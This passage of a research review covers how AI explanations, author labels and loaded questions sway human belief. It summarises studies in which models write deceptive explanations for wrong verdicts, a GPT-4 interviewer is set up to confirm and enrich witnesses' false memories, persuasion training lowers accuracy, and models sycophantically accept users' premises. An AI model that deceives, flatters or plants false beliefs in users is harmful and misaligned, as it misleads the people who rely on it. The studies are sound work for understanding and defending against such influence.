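This evidence is weaker than one would expect from the number of judgments. The reported test treats the judgments as independent, but each person made 20 of them, and they all concerned the same 40 claims. The effect might not have been significant in a test that allowed for this. A significant result for false claims and a nonsignificant one for true claims also don't establish that the effects differ, because an effect on true claims could have been too small to detect.

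Participants tended to believe what they read, accepting 70% of the true claims and 55% of the false ones. This tendency was strongest on familiar topics, where they were more confident but rejected fewer of the false claims. De Lima and colleagues report that framing effects appeared only on these topics, and that participants accepted false claims significantly more often than chance in the emotional and prestige versions. But participants also accepted 66% of the false claims on familiar topics in the original wording. Much of the error therefore occurred without any change in style.

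Some of the rewordings also add a claim. When a statement is false, the claim that it is "widely acknowledged" may well be false too, and a reader who trusts that phrase then gets bad evidence as well as a different tone. A chatbot limited to true statements couldn't use the phrase when it was false, but it could still call Vaughan a legend.

Information about who wrote something can steer readers even when it is accurate. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 Americans to rate how logical comments on news stories were, on a scale from 1 to 5, and how much they trusted the commenter. Each person rated 32 comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a hasty generalization. Every group saw the same comments, but with a different label naming the author.

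| Label on the comments | How logical the flawed comments seemed | Trust in the commenter |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 2.40 | 2.83 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |

Labels that put a human first raised the ratings of flawed comments by almost a point, while ratings of sound comments stayed at about 3.8 in every group. People who saw these labels were therefore much worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, but just as confident. They also finished about three minutes sooner, which suggests they read less carefully.

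People had written all the comments with AI assistance, so one of the two misleading labels was true. But it was irrelevant to what readers were judging, since an argument is valid or invalid whoever wrote it. Participants rated unlabeled comments as low as those labeled as AI, so they weren't marking AI comments down. Mentioning a human author seems to have made them more lenient.

The participants had just read an introduction to logical fallacies, and half the comments they saw were flawed. Readers who come across an occasional fallacy online may already be less critical, in which case a label would increase their leniency less. On other questions, a label can be useful evidence. A patient deciding whether to trust the survival figures for her operation has good reason to care whether a cancer specialist checked them. But if the chatbot then argues from those figures that she should choose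 surgery, she can't judge from the specialist's name whether the conclusion follows.

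## How explanations make wrong answers convincing

A chatbot that lists only the favorable migraine trials can mislead its user without saying anything false. Chatbots also give wrong answers, usually with reasons attached. A deceptive explanation argues for a false verdict on a claim, for example by listing reasons to believe a made-up headline. People might accept the verdict just as readily without the reasons, so to measure what the reasons add, researchers have to compare the same wrong verdict with and without them.

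### Mistakes and lies that read alike

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a reader who doubts a headline calling vaccine production the leading cause of the climate crisis and asks an AI assistant about it. The assistant answers that vaccine makers use lyophilization (freeze-drying) and chromatography (a way of separating mixtures), and that both release gases that make climate change worse. Vaccine makers do use both processes, as the reader could confirm by looking them up, but there is no evidence that these processes add significantly to greenhouse gas emissions.

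Explanations like this can come from a model's errors or from someone who wants them.

| Cause | What happens | Does anyone mean to mislead? |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The model produces a false fact, such as a study that doesn't exist | No |
| Faulty reasoning | The model draws the wrong conclusion from true facts, as when one put the symptoms of an aneurysm down to a hangover | No |
| Sycophancy | The model gives reasons for what the user already seems to believe | No |
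| Propaganda | Someone has a model write false political arguments and posts them as ordinary users' comments | Yes |
| Clickbait | A video channel tells children that the pyramids generated electricity, because such videos attract views | Yes |

Whether a false explanation is deliberate or accidental matters for assigning blame and preventing a repeat, but the reader sees the same text either way. We can therefore learn something about accidental false explanations from an experiment in which researchers requested them on purpose. The comparison is imperfect because a propagandist can generate many drafts and keep the most convincing, whereas nobody selects accidental errors for their persuasiveness.

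### What the reasons add to a wrong verdict

In the experiment by Danry and colleagues, 589 Americans each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, an AI system gave its verdict, and participants could revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict ("This is false"), while others also saw a reason ("This is false because…"). Everyone received both right and wrong verdicts. The table shows the average final ratings that the paper's regression implies.

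| Headline and verdict | Verdict alone | Verdict with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False headline, correctly called false | 1.68 | 1.61 |
| False headline, wrongly called true | 2.39 | 2.64 |
| True headline, correctly called true | 3.62 | 3.77 |
| True headline, wrongly called false | 2.61 | 2.36 |

Without an explanation, people believed false headlines 0.71 points more after a wrong verdict than after a correct one. Explanations widened that difference by 0.32 points. For true headlines, a wrong verdict without an explanation lowered belief by 1.01 points, and explanations increased that drop by 0.40. The paper's text gives these drops as 1.72 and 0.72, but those figures are interaction terms, which measure the difference between the effects on true and false headlines. Subtracting 0.71 and 0.32 from them gives the actual drops.

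Most of the effect on belief came from the verdict itself. Adding reasons to a wrong verdict changed the average ratings in the table by only about a quarter of a point, lowering them for true headlines and raising them for false ones, but this was enough to reverse their order. After wrong verdicts alone, participants believed true headlines slightly more than false ones (2.61 against 2.39). When the wrong verdicts came with reasons, they believed the false headlines more (2.64 against 2.36). All four averages are below the midpoint of the scale, so the typical participant doubted true and false headlines alike. Participants' accuracy was 14 percentage points lower after a deceptive explanation than in their first ratings.

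Another 610 people did the same task with trivia statements. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false statements by 1.19 points, and adding an explanation had no significant further effect. Perhaps people have so little knowledge or opinion about trivia that they accept a verdict without needing a reason. They are more resistant when a headline is about politics or public health, so an explanation can help persuade them.

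The paper's title also claims that deceptive explanations change people's beliefs more often than honest ones. Deceptive explanations did move ratings further, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones according to the text, although a table in the paper labels the two figures differently. This comparison was not preregistered, and the difference can also be explained largely by how much room ratings had to move, rather than by persuasive skill. An honest explanation often confirms what the participant already thought, and someone who has rated a false headline 1.5 can't move much further toward "definitely false". A deceptive explanation pushes the same person toward the other end of the scale, where there is more room to move. The comparison of wrong verdicts with and without reasons is better evidence that the reasons themselves mislead.

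GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, wrote the explanations. The researchers had it produce five honest and five deceptive explanations for each of 40 headlines, then ranked them by how closely they matched the headline and how little they repeated themselves. After checking the facts and logic of the best ones, they kept 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. Participants therefore read GPT-3's better explanations. A propagandist would make a similar selection, but it probably overstates how convincing the model's unfiltered mistakes were. Current models write more fluently and make fewer mistakes, so the experiment can't show how often a user today would meet a convincing false explanation.

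### Who resisted

The logical validity of the explanations did make a difference. Danry and colleagues classed each explanation as valid or invalid, treating the AI's verdict as its conclusion. Suppose an AI system supports the headline about vaccines by claiming that vaccine factories emit more carbon than all other industries combined. This explanation is valid because the headline would follow if the claim were true, even though the claim is absurd. The explanation about freeze-drying is invalid because a process can release some gas without being the leading cause of anything.

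People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanations were invalid than when they were valid (p = 0.02). For true headlines that the AI called false, validity made no significant difference. This may be because a weak reason is enough to make people doubt a story, while they need a sound-looking one to believe an odd story.

This gives reason to hope that training in logic will protect people, but the evidence is thin. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so the valid and invalid explanations were attached to different headlines, some of which may have been easier to doubt. The paper also describes the analysis as covering only ratings made with an explanation on screen, but its table counts all 11,780 headline ratings. These problems make the size of the effect less reliable than its direction.

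A habit of careful thinking gave people no clear protection against wrong verdicts. Participants took a short version of the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. In earlier research, people with high scores were better at spotting false news. In this study, scores made no significant difference to how far wrong verdicts moved people, with or without explanations. Three puzzles measure a thinking style only roughly, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Danry and colleagues suggest that when a system is presented as a fact-checker, reflective people may defer to it instead of judging for themselves.

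People who trusted AI more gave more weight to its wrong verdicts, but adding an explanation had about the same extra effect on skeptics as on enthusiasts. A skeptic who discounts an AI's unexplained verdict may still feel obliged to consider its argument.

People who called themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic seem to have been no easier to fool than everyone else when the AI gave deceptive explanations of false headlines. The paper reports that they might be more susceptible, but the coefficient behind this (0.18, p = 0.02) measures how much the influence of knowledge changed, and has to be combined with the others in the model. Together they come to −0.05, or almost no relationship. People who considered themselves knowledgeable therefore seem to have lost the small advantage they had when the AI was honest.

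### Sounding like an expert

If the reasons matter, their style might matter too. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, approached this as a security problem. They considered an attacker who cannot change an AI system's answers but can change how it explains them, and who wants people to keep trusting the wrong ones. Their measure of the attacker's success is the trust miscalibration gap:

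ΔT(q, s) = E[T(u, q, e_A(q, s))] − E[T(u, q, e_B(q))]

Here T is the trust, from 1 to 7, that user u reports after reading question q with an answer and an explanation. The explanation e_A argues for a wrong answer in style s, e_B supports the right answer, and E is the average over users. The gap is the average trust in the wrong answer minus the average trust in the right one, so ratings of 4.9 and 5.0 give a gap of −0.1. Users who could tell right answers from wrong ones would produce a large negative gap. A gap of zero means they trust both equally on average, and a positive gap means they trust the wrong answers more.

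Each of 205 participants saw 40 exam-style questions, each with an AI's answer and explanation. The answer was right for 10 questions and wrong for 30. Overall, participants rated their trust in right answers only about 0.37 points higher than in wrong ones. They also said what each rating was based on. In about 65% of cases they cited the explanation, and those ratings were 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could easily be chance. When they cited their own knowledge, the ratings were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones.

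People who didn't know the answer got almost no help from the explanations in telling right answers from wrong ones. This doesn't show that reading the explanation causes the problem, because people who know the answer will naturally credit their own knowledge, while those who don't know it have little but the explanation to go on. On easy questions, trust scores were 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones, but on hard questions participants trusted wrong answers slightly more.

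The subject also made a large difference.

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 | +0.51 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 | +0.34 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 | −1.03 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 | −1.12 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 | −1.29 |

Readers can follow a mathematical argument and find the step that fails, and many remember some history they can check a claim against. They can't check a claim about a drug's effect on the liver in either way. The lung cancer patient's questions fall in one of the two groups of subjects where wrong answers were most convincing.

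People trusted wrong answers most when the explanations resembled sober expert advice, with references or statistics, a neutral tone and a type of reasoning that suited the subject. Flattery and emotional appeals generally did worse. The size of these differences is hard to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about what was compared. Its formula compares a styled explanation of a wrong answer with a plain explanation of the right one, but in its description of the experiment, both explanations use the same template. If the right answers were explained more plainly, then where wrong answers were trusted more, part of the gap would reflect the appeal of citations, which might have raised trust in right answers just as much.

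The experiment also used an unusually high share of wrong answers, three for every right one, but average trust fell only from 4.9 to about 4.5 over the 40 questions. Participants rated their trust but made no decisions based on it, so the experiment does not show how many would have acted on a wrong answer.

### When persuasion is too obvious

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income, using a short table of facts about the person. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction. Three quarters also read an explanation that the model had written under instructions to be neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

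The researchers predicted in a preregistered plan that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately. They also expected worse calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Accuracy and calibration did not change measurably. People followed the AI more often when they read explanations, but the increase was statistically significant only for the neutral ones. It was smaller for the somewhat persuasive explanations. The extremely persuasive ones seem to have put some readers off, perhaps because people recognized their exaggerated and manipulative language as a sales pitch.

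People relied more on a system that is usually right, yet their accuracy didn't improve. This can happen if explanations increase reliance on wrong predictions more than on right ones. Suppose the AI is right in 70% of cases, roughly GPT-4o's record here. If explanations make people follow right predictions 3 percentage points more often, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 points. If they also make people follow wrong predictions 7 points more often, accuracy falls by 0.3 × 7 = 2.1 points, and the two effects cancel out.

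Those numbers are invented, but Marusich and colleagues found a similar pattern. Much of the additional reliance was on wrong predictions, so people who read explanations seemed less able to tell when the AI was wrong. People who read the extremely persuasive explanations also took much longer to decide, even though timing started only after the whole explanation had appeared. Both findings were exploratory.

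Unlike the deceptive explanations, which the model was told to write for answers it had not given, these explanations supported the model's own predictions, some of which were wrong. The participants also learned after each decision whether they had been right, which should have taught them that the AI was fallible. A patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice may not find out for years that it was wrong, or may never connect the outcome with the advice.

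Research on political persuasion has tested on a much larger scale whether convincing answers are also accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions about how to argue made them up to 27% more persuasive. The methods worked largely by getting models to give more information. Where they increased persuasion, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

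This does not show that false claims persuade better than true ones. A model that has to produce one claim after another may run out of accurate ones, and the listener has no time to check any of them. The result does fit the two experiments on style. Apparent evidence persuades people more reliably than enthusiasm does, and a system can produce apparent evidence whether or not it has real evidence.

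### Confidence without a right answer

Many questions that people ask a chatbot, such as whether a news article leans left or right, have no agreed answer to score the chatbot against. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) asked 124 Americans to read short extracts from three articles about the same story and classify each as left, center or right. Participants then saw GPT-4's label for each article with an explanation, and classified the article again. Half got a one-sentence explanation, and half got a more detailed one in three points.

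The researchers' reference for each article was its publisher's political leaning, as rated by the website AllSides. A label that disagrees with the reference isn't necessarily wrong, because a conservative paper can print a neutral report. The AI matched the reference on 49% of the articles people judged.

Participants' average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale. It rose by 0.46 when the AI matched the reference and by 0.45 when it didn't. Participants also moved toward the AI's answers in both cases. When the AI matched the reference, the share of participants' answers that also matched rose from 68% to 76%. When it differed, that share fell from 26% to 18%. In total, 19 answers moved to the reference label and 19 moved away from it, so participants became more confident without matching the reference more often.

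The experiment could not isolate the explanations' effect because no group saw the label alone. It also had no group that only read the article twice, and a second reading might raise anyone's confidence. Comparing short and detailed explanations is more informative. People changed 37 of 186 answers after a detailed explanation and 14 of 186 after a short one. When their first answer differed from the AI's label, they switched to that label 42% of the time after a detailed explanation and 15% of the time after a short one.

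The model produced the two versions in separate requests and gave different labels for 8 of the 60 articles, but the difference remained when Wang and colleagues excluded those articles. The size of the difference is uncertain because only 51 answers changed. The detailed explanations may have contained better reasons, or readers may have found three points more convincing than one simply because there were more of them. On a subjective question, a reader can reasonably move toward the AI's answer after seeing something they had missed. The rise in confidence is harder to defend, since it was the same regardless of how good the AI's label was by the only available standard.

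### What a reader can check

The existence of an explanation is no evidence that the answer is right. For every headline in their experiment, Danry and colleagues had the same model explain why it was true and why it was false. If a system can produce fluent reasons for either verdict, only the content of those reasons should change anybody's mind.

Readers can start by checking whether the argument is valid. Questions from an AI can prompt this check, but readers can also do it without one. Even a reader who knows no chemistry can reject the freeze-drying argument this way, because the argument never compares vaccine factories with power stations or cars. The experiment on headlines suggests that some people already do something like this unprompted, at least when an explanation supports a false story.

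The check cannot catch the argument that starts from the claim that vaccine factories emit more than all other industries combined, because the argument is valid and only its starting fact is false. A reader has to look that fact up, and references deserve particular suspicion because they increase trust before anyone has opened them. Fan and colleagues propose that AI systems automatically check every number and citation and mark those they cannot verify. They have not tested this proposal, and it would miss an explanation built from true facts selected to mislead.

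Knowledge helps when it extends to the answer itself. Participants who based their trust on what they knew were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but those who rated themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic had no clear protection. People can test which kind of knowledge they have by writing down an answer before reading the AI's. If nothing comes to mind, they need an outside source, because they would otherwise have only the AI's explanation to judge by.

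Gushing or manipulative language is a fair reason for doubt, but its absence doesn't make an explanation safe to trust, since only the neutral explanations clearly increased reliance. A reader's own feeling of certainty is also a poor guide, because in the news experiment it grew by the same amount either way.

Asking the chatbot for the strongest case against its own answer takes little effort, and the earlier fact-checking work on two-sided explanations gives some reason to expect this to help. But two fluent arguments may leave the reader as doubtful about a true answer as about a false one. If the chatbot has mixed up the survival figures for surgery and radiation, the lung cancer patient could read a strong case for each treatment and still be relying on the wrong numbers. She would learn more by checking the figures in the original study.

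## Questions that contain their own answer

A patient can look up a false survival figure that a chatbot states, but a false claim is harder to notice inside a question. Anyone who answers "How fast was the car going when it smashed into the other?" with a speed, high or low, accepts that the car smashed into the other. An assumption built into a question like this is called a presupposition. To reject it ("It only touched the other car"), people have to stop answering the question.

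In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Loftus and Palmer showed 45 students short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going, changing only the verb in the question. The average estimate was about 41 miles per hour with "smashed", 39 with "collided", 38 with "bumped", 34 with "hit" and 32 with "contacted".

Students who had no idea of the speed may have taken the verb as a hint without remembering the accident differently. Loftus and Palmer therefore ran a second experiment with 150 students and asked them a week later whether they had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. Sixteen of the 50 students who had read "smashed" reported glass, compared with seven of the 50 who had read "hit" and six of the 50 who had not been asked about speed. The verb seems to have changed what at least some students remembered.

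### A chatbot that interviews witnesses

Fifty years later, Loftus joined researchers at the MIT Media Lab to test whether a chatbot's questions could have a similar effect. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery at a store. A control group of 50 then took a memory test without an interview. The other 150 first answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which were misleading. One was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car". The robbers had come on foot, but answering either yes or no implied that there was a car.

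Fifty people answered these questions in an online survey. Another 50 answered them in a conversation with a chatbot that asked the next question without commenting, and the last 50 with a chatbot that used GPT-4 to comment on their answers. The researchers had instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to confirm false answers and often to add detail. When a participant agreed about the camera, it praised their attention and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle.

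All participants took a memory test with questions about the video, including the five false details, and took it again a week later. The table shows the average number of false details they accepted.

| Before the memory test | Accepted the same day | Accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot without comments | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot with comments | 36.4% | 36.8% |

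The misleading questions alone doubled the rate in the survey, which contained nothing else. Asking them in a chat instead made no significant difference (p = 0.59). The GPT-4 chatbot's comments raised the rate by almost ten percentage points compared with the chatbot that made no comments (p = 0.04), about as much as the misleading questions had raised it in the survey.

Besides flattering participants, those comments could also counter their doubts. When one participant was unsure whether any of the robbers had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this did not match its records but that a tattoo might have been easy to miss. The participant later reported having seen one. The 36% therefore shows what a chatbot can do when someone sets it up to mislead, but it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary chatbot plants false memories.

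The false memories lasted the week, but the gap between the GPT-4 group and the control group shrank from 26 points to 16, because the control group accepted almost twice as many false details the second time. Chan and colleagues suggest that people had lost track of where a detail came from. The first memory test may have contributed, because it asked everyone whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo, so even the control group had come across the tattoo before the second test.

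Chan and colleagues also report that the GPT-4 group was about twice as confident in its false memories as the control group, averaging 1.02 against 0.48 on a scale that goes up to 3. But any answer that counted as a false memory scored at least 1, so the control group's average must include zeros for details that people did not accept. The confidence measure therefore partly recounts how many false memories people had.

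### Checking a step or supplying a fact

AI-framed questions helped people notice flawed arguments. Like the AI's questions about the robbery, they can be yes-or-no questions. One way to tell the two kinds apart is to look at what a person accepts by answering, whether the answer is yes or no.

| Question | What yes and no both accept | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Was there a camera where the robbers dropped off the car? | The robbers had a car | The interviewer, who knew it was false |
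| One player was aggressive after a violent game. Does this mean that anyone who plays such games will be? | One player was aggressive | The argument the person is judging |
| Does the failure of one equality bill mean that other government action would fail? | The bill failed | The argument the person is judging, which is wrong about this |

The question about video games repeats the argument's reason and asks the person to check whether the conclusion follows, without adding any facts. The question about the robbery slips in a fact that only the video could confirm, and gives the witness nothing to check.

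The question about the equality bill points to a real gap in the writer's argument, but it also repeats the false claim about the bill, which readers may take as confirmed because the AI used it too. The AI could instead ask, "The writer claims that the bill failed. If it did, would that show that other government action would fail?" This wording addresses the same step in the argument but leaves the reader free to doubt the claim.

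Anyone who writes such questions, or instructs a model to, can apply the same test. They can list the claims a person would have to accept to give any answer, then look for a source outside the question for each one. The test won't catch every kind of steering, since a question with no false presupposition can still hint at the answer or draw attention away from something more important.

### When the user's question is loaded

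Users ask loaded questions as well. The lung cancer patient might type, "Since surgery is so much more dangerous, how long would radiation give me?" If a chatbot simply replies with a survival figure, it accepts her view of surgery. She may only have been guessing, but a system she consulted for its knowledge appears to agree with her. The GPT-4 interviewer did this on instruction when it built on a witness's mistake.

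Ordinary chatbots can leave a false presupposition in a question uncorrected without being told to. Yun and colleagues cite research by Zhu and colleagues in which leading models corrected false presuppositions in questions about cancer less than half the time.

Sycophancy is one possible reason. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and, as Danry and colleagues note, this feedback may favor answers that match users' beliefs over true ones. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Framing QA*, that a model reasons from the assumption in a loaded question as it would from any other information, whether or not the user seems to care about it. If they are right, training a model to keep its answer when users push back would not be enough, because a user may ask a loaded question without disputing anything the model has said.

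Kim and colleagues' benchmark contains 54,756 questions about 756 cases in law, finance, medicine and household robotics. In one legal case, someone wants to know how to file a small claim against a national chain whose local store has closed. The correct category is "courts", and "consumer" is one of the wrong ones. The benchmark presents the misleading suggestion at three levels. At the root level, the question names the wrong category ("Is this a consumer question?"). At the propositional level, a neutral question comes with a premise that favors the wrong category, such as the user's unhappiness with the store. The global level combines the root-level question with the premise.

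They tested nine open models, which anyone can download and run. The models answered neutral multiple-choice questions correctly 55% to 62% of the time. The next table shows how accuracy changed for the smallest and largest model in each family when the question named an option. Sizes are in billions (B) of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Question names the right option | Question names a wrong option |
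|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 28% |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 55% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 80% | 44% |
| Phi-4 14B | 70% | 55% |

The small models often agreed with whatever answer the question suggested. The larger ones did so much less, and Llama 3.1 70B was only six points more accurate when the user's suggestion was right than when it was wrong. Its lower score on questions that suggested the right answer isn't necessarily a weakness, because a model that agrees with every suggestion will do very well on those questions.

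When the premises were misleading but the question was not, accuracy ranged from 67% to 85%, surprisingly higher than with the neutral question. The premises may have pointed the models to relevant parts of the case, or the wording may still have hinted at the right answer. In the paper's yes-or-no example at this level, the correct category appears in the question. The result is therefore weak evidence that models can resist misleading premises.

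Kim and colleagues found that no model correctly answered every yes-or-no version of the questions about any case. But each case had more than 54 versions, and some have debatable answers. One asks whether the small claim is a courts question "based on" the user's unhappiness with the closed store. The benchmark counts only "no" as correct, although the case is a courts question. A sensible person would reply, "Yes, but not for that reason." The models had room for only a few words and earned credit only for a plain yes or no, so they got no credit for challenging a loaded question, even though that is the best response.

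Yun and colleagues' medical experiment offers evidence for both explanations. The framing effect grew over several turns, which fits sycophancy, though an early mistake could also have carried over into later answers. In the last turn, the simulated user thanked the model for its advice and planned either to go ahead "as you recommended" or to avoid the treatment because the model had discouraged it. The script was the same whatever the model had advised, so the user could presuppose a recommendation that the model never made.

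On the other hand, the effect was largest for the plain "how effective" and "how ineffective" pair, and neither question states an opinion that the model could agree with to please the user. "How ineffective is it?" does suggest that the treatment works poorly, so this pattern fits Kim and colleagues' account better.

A user could easily miss the difference, because two answers to opposite questions overlapped in wording and cited articles about as much as two answers to the same question, even though they more often reached different conclusions. The framing effect did not differ significantly between questions in plain language and questions in medical terms. The experiment measured how stable the answers were, not how well they matched the evidence, since two answers that agree can both be wrong.

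### Gains, losses and reasoning models

A user can also influence a model by describing the same outcomes as gains or losses. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models choices modeled on the disease problem. Each choice was between a safe option that would keep a third of something for certain and a gamble that would keep all or none of it. The models answered without working through the problem first. All six chose the safe option less often when the wording described losses. The drop ranged from 27 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick.

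Wang and Zhang (2026), *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found almost as wide a swing across a much larger set of models. They asked each of 82 models, 20 times per wording, to imagine a vote by everyone alive. The first wording states that people who choose A survive, and that people who choose B die if fewer than half choose B. The second states that if most people choose A, those who chose B die, but if most choose B, everyone survives. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second.

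Wang and Zhang consider the two versions logically equivalent, and their outcomes match except in an exact tie, which the second version leaves open. But only the first states outright that A is always safe, and only the second mentions that everyone could survive. The versions therefore differ more in emphasis than in whether they describe gains or losses. Changing one's choice between them may even be reasonable, since B is less dangerous if the wording is likely to attract other voters to it.

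Some models seem much less sensitive to framing. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) had 20 models and 360 Americans choose between pairs of gambles. Reasoning models such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which train on problems that take several steps to solve, were largely insensitive to whether the gambles appeared as gains or losses. Conversational models such as GPT-4.1 were highly sensitive, more so than the people. When Ge and colleagues compared versions of the same open model, training in mathematical reasoning seemed to explain the difference.

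That training could help because the gambles can be compared by calculation. A model that multiplies each payoff by its probability gets the same result under either wording, and the reasoning models chose much like a player who always takes the higher average payoff. But Ge and colleagues tested only three pairs of gambles, and most requests for advice can't be answered with this kind of calculation.

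*Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on such requests, using 240 scenarios about decisions like starting a treatment, making an investment or pursuing a refund. Each scenario gave either the chance of success, such as 60%, or the matching chance of not succeeding, 40%. The models had to recommend the action, advise against it or answer "uncertain". Their recommendations changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases.

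Two of the seven models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, changed their advice in 33.4% and 32.6% of cases. Ge and colleagues had classed Gemini 2.5 Pro among the insensitive reasoning models, so their finding seems to hold for gambles but not for advice in general. When Zhang and colleagues rewrote a smaller set of scenarios in a conversational style, Gemini's rate was only 14.1%, so a model's sensitivity can depend heavily on the prompt.

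The models switched between yes and no in only 0.6% of cases. The most common change was from uncertainty when they read about success to advising against the action when they read about failure. That could still decide whether a patient discusses a treatment with her doctor or drops the idea. Random variation doesn't explain the difference, since in the smaller set, repeating an identical prompt changed the recommendation 7% of the time, compared with 34% for opposite wordings. Three people who rated 140 pairs of answers, without knowing which wording had produced them, also found that the answers to loss wording made the action sound riskier.

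Some of this variation may be defensible. A person who mentions failure may be more worried about it than one who mentions success, and an adviser could reasonably take that into account. Zhang and colleagues accept that different advice can be justified when a scenario leaves the person's preferences open. But the models could infer those preferences only from a few words, and a user who copied "40% chance of failure" from a leaflet would have revealed nothing about hers.

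### Rewriting the question before answering it

Zhang and colleagues tried two remedies on three of the models. In the first, which they call probability canonicalization, the prompt gave the chances of both success and failure in a standard form. In the second, they kept the user's wording and added an instruction for the model to work out both probabilities and base its advice on them.

| Prompt | Recommendation changed with the wording |
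|---|---|
| Conversational wording, no remedy | 34.2% |
| Instruction to use both probabilities | 22.8% |
| Both probabilities stated in the prompt | 6.7% |

Stating both numbers reduced the changes to about the level of random variation. This is expected, because it removes most of the difference between the two prompts, but it is useful because a system could rewrite users' questions this way automatically. Telling the model to ignore the framing was much less reliable. Zhang and colleagues measured only consistency, so their results don't show whether the advice was good.

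Giving models more information helps less predictably. Chandramouli and Gernand let models open up to four of seven cards about the two options before choosing. The gap between GPT-4.1's choices under gain and loss wording fell from 62 points with no cards to 4 with four cards, but GPT-4o-mini's rose from 60 to 66. Most of the cards also gave reasons against the gamble, so they could have pushed a model toward the safe option without making it less sensitive to wording.

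A false presupposition is harder to neutralize than the framing of a percentage. The system can convert a 40% chance of failure into a 60% chance of success, but it can't tell from a question about the robbers' car whether they had one. It has to find the assumption and then check it, or at least mark it as unverified. One way to neutralize an assumption is to rewrite what the user said as a neutral question before answering, so that "Is this a consumer question?" becomes "What kind of legal question is this?"

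Kim and colleagues also tested neutral questions about the same cases, so their results give a rough idea of how much neutral rewording could help. Even a perfect rewrite could not have raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on questions that named a wrong option by more than about a point. Mistral 7B had far more to gain, because it was right on only 28% of those questions, and no model scored below 55% on the neutral ones. But rewording would also have removed the benefit Mistral got from correct suggestions, which had raised its accuracy to 88%. If users suggested the right answer half the time, Mistral would average about 58% on their loaded questions, roughly what the models scored on neutral ones. By accuracy alone, rewording would be worthwhile for Mistral only if users were wrong about half the time or more.

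However, accuracy alone doesn't account for why people ask. They often give a chatbot their guess to find out whether it is right, and if the model tends to agree with any guess, its agreement tells them little, even when the guess is right. If the question were first restated neutrally, agreement would be real evidence for the guess.

The rewrite also has to keep whatever the user needs addressed. The lung cancer patient's question could become "How do surgery and radiation compare in risk and survival?" She is right about the immediate danger of surgery, by the figures in the McNeil experiment. But if a chatbot gave her only the five-year figure for radiation, it would answer her question truthfully, and she might never learn that more people survive five years with surgery, which she had ruled out. A better reply would confirm the risk of the operation, since that is what frightens her,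 and then give both five-year figures.

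## Tests for when framing becomes manipulation

A chatbot that gives the lung cancer patient only the five-year figure for radiation answers her truthfully but leaves her less informed than she could be. Some philosophers would call this manipulation only if someone had hidden a purpose from her. Others would ask whether the answer gave her a false impression, or whether anyone cared if it did. Philosophers generally agree that manipulation is neither rational persuasion, which offers people reasons they can examine, nor coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative, but they disagree about which kinds of influence between the two count as manipulation.

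The rival accounts are easier to compare when tested on the same five cases. The frames come from the experiments and examples described earlier, but the motives are invented, because most of the accounts can't be applied without a motive.

| Case | What happens | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a logical gap | A chatbot asks whether one violent player shows that games make players violent | Its designers want users to find the gap themselves |
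| Rewritten explanation | A system that relied on education says it relied mostly on occupation | Users who favor occupation then agree with it more often |
| Selected facts | A chatbot reports three favorable migraine trials whenever it can find three | The drug's maker wants sales |
| Leading question | A chatbot asks a witness about the place where the robbers left their car | Its operator knows there was no car and wants the witness to remember one |
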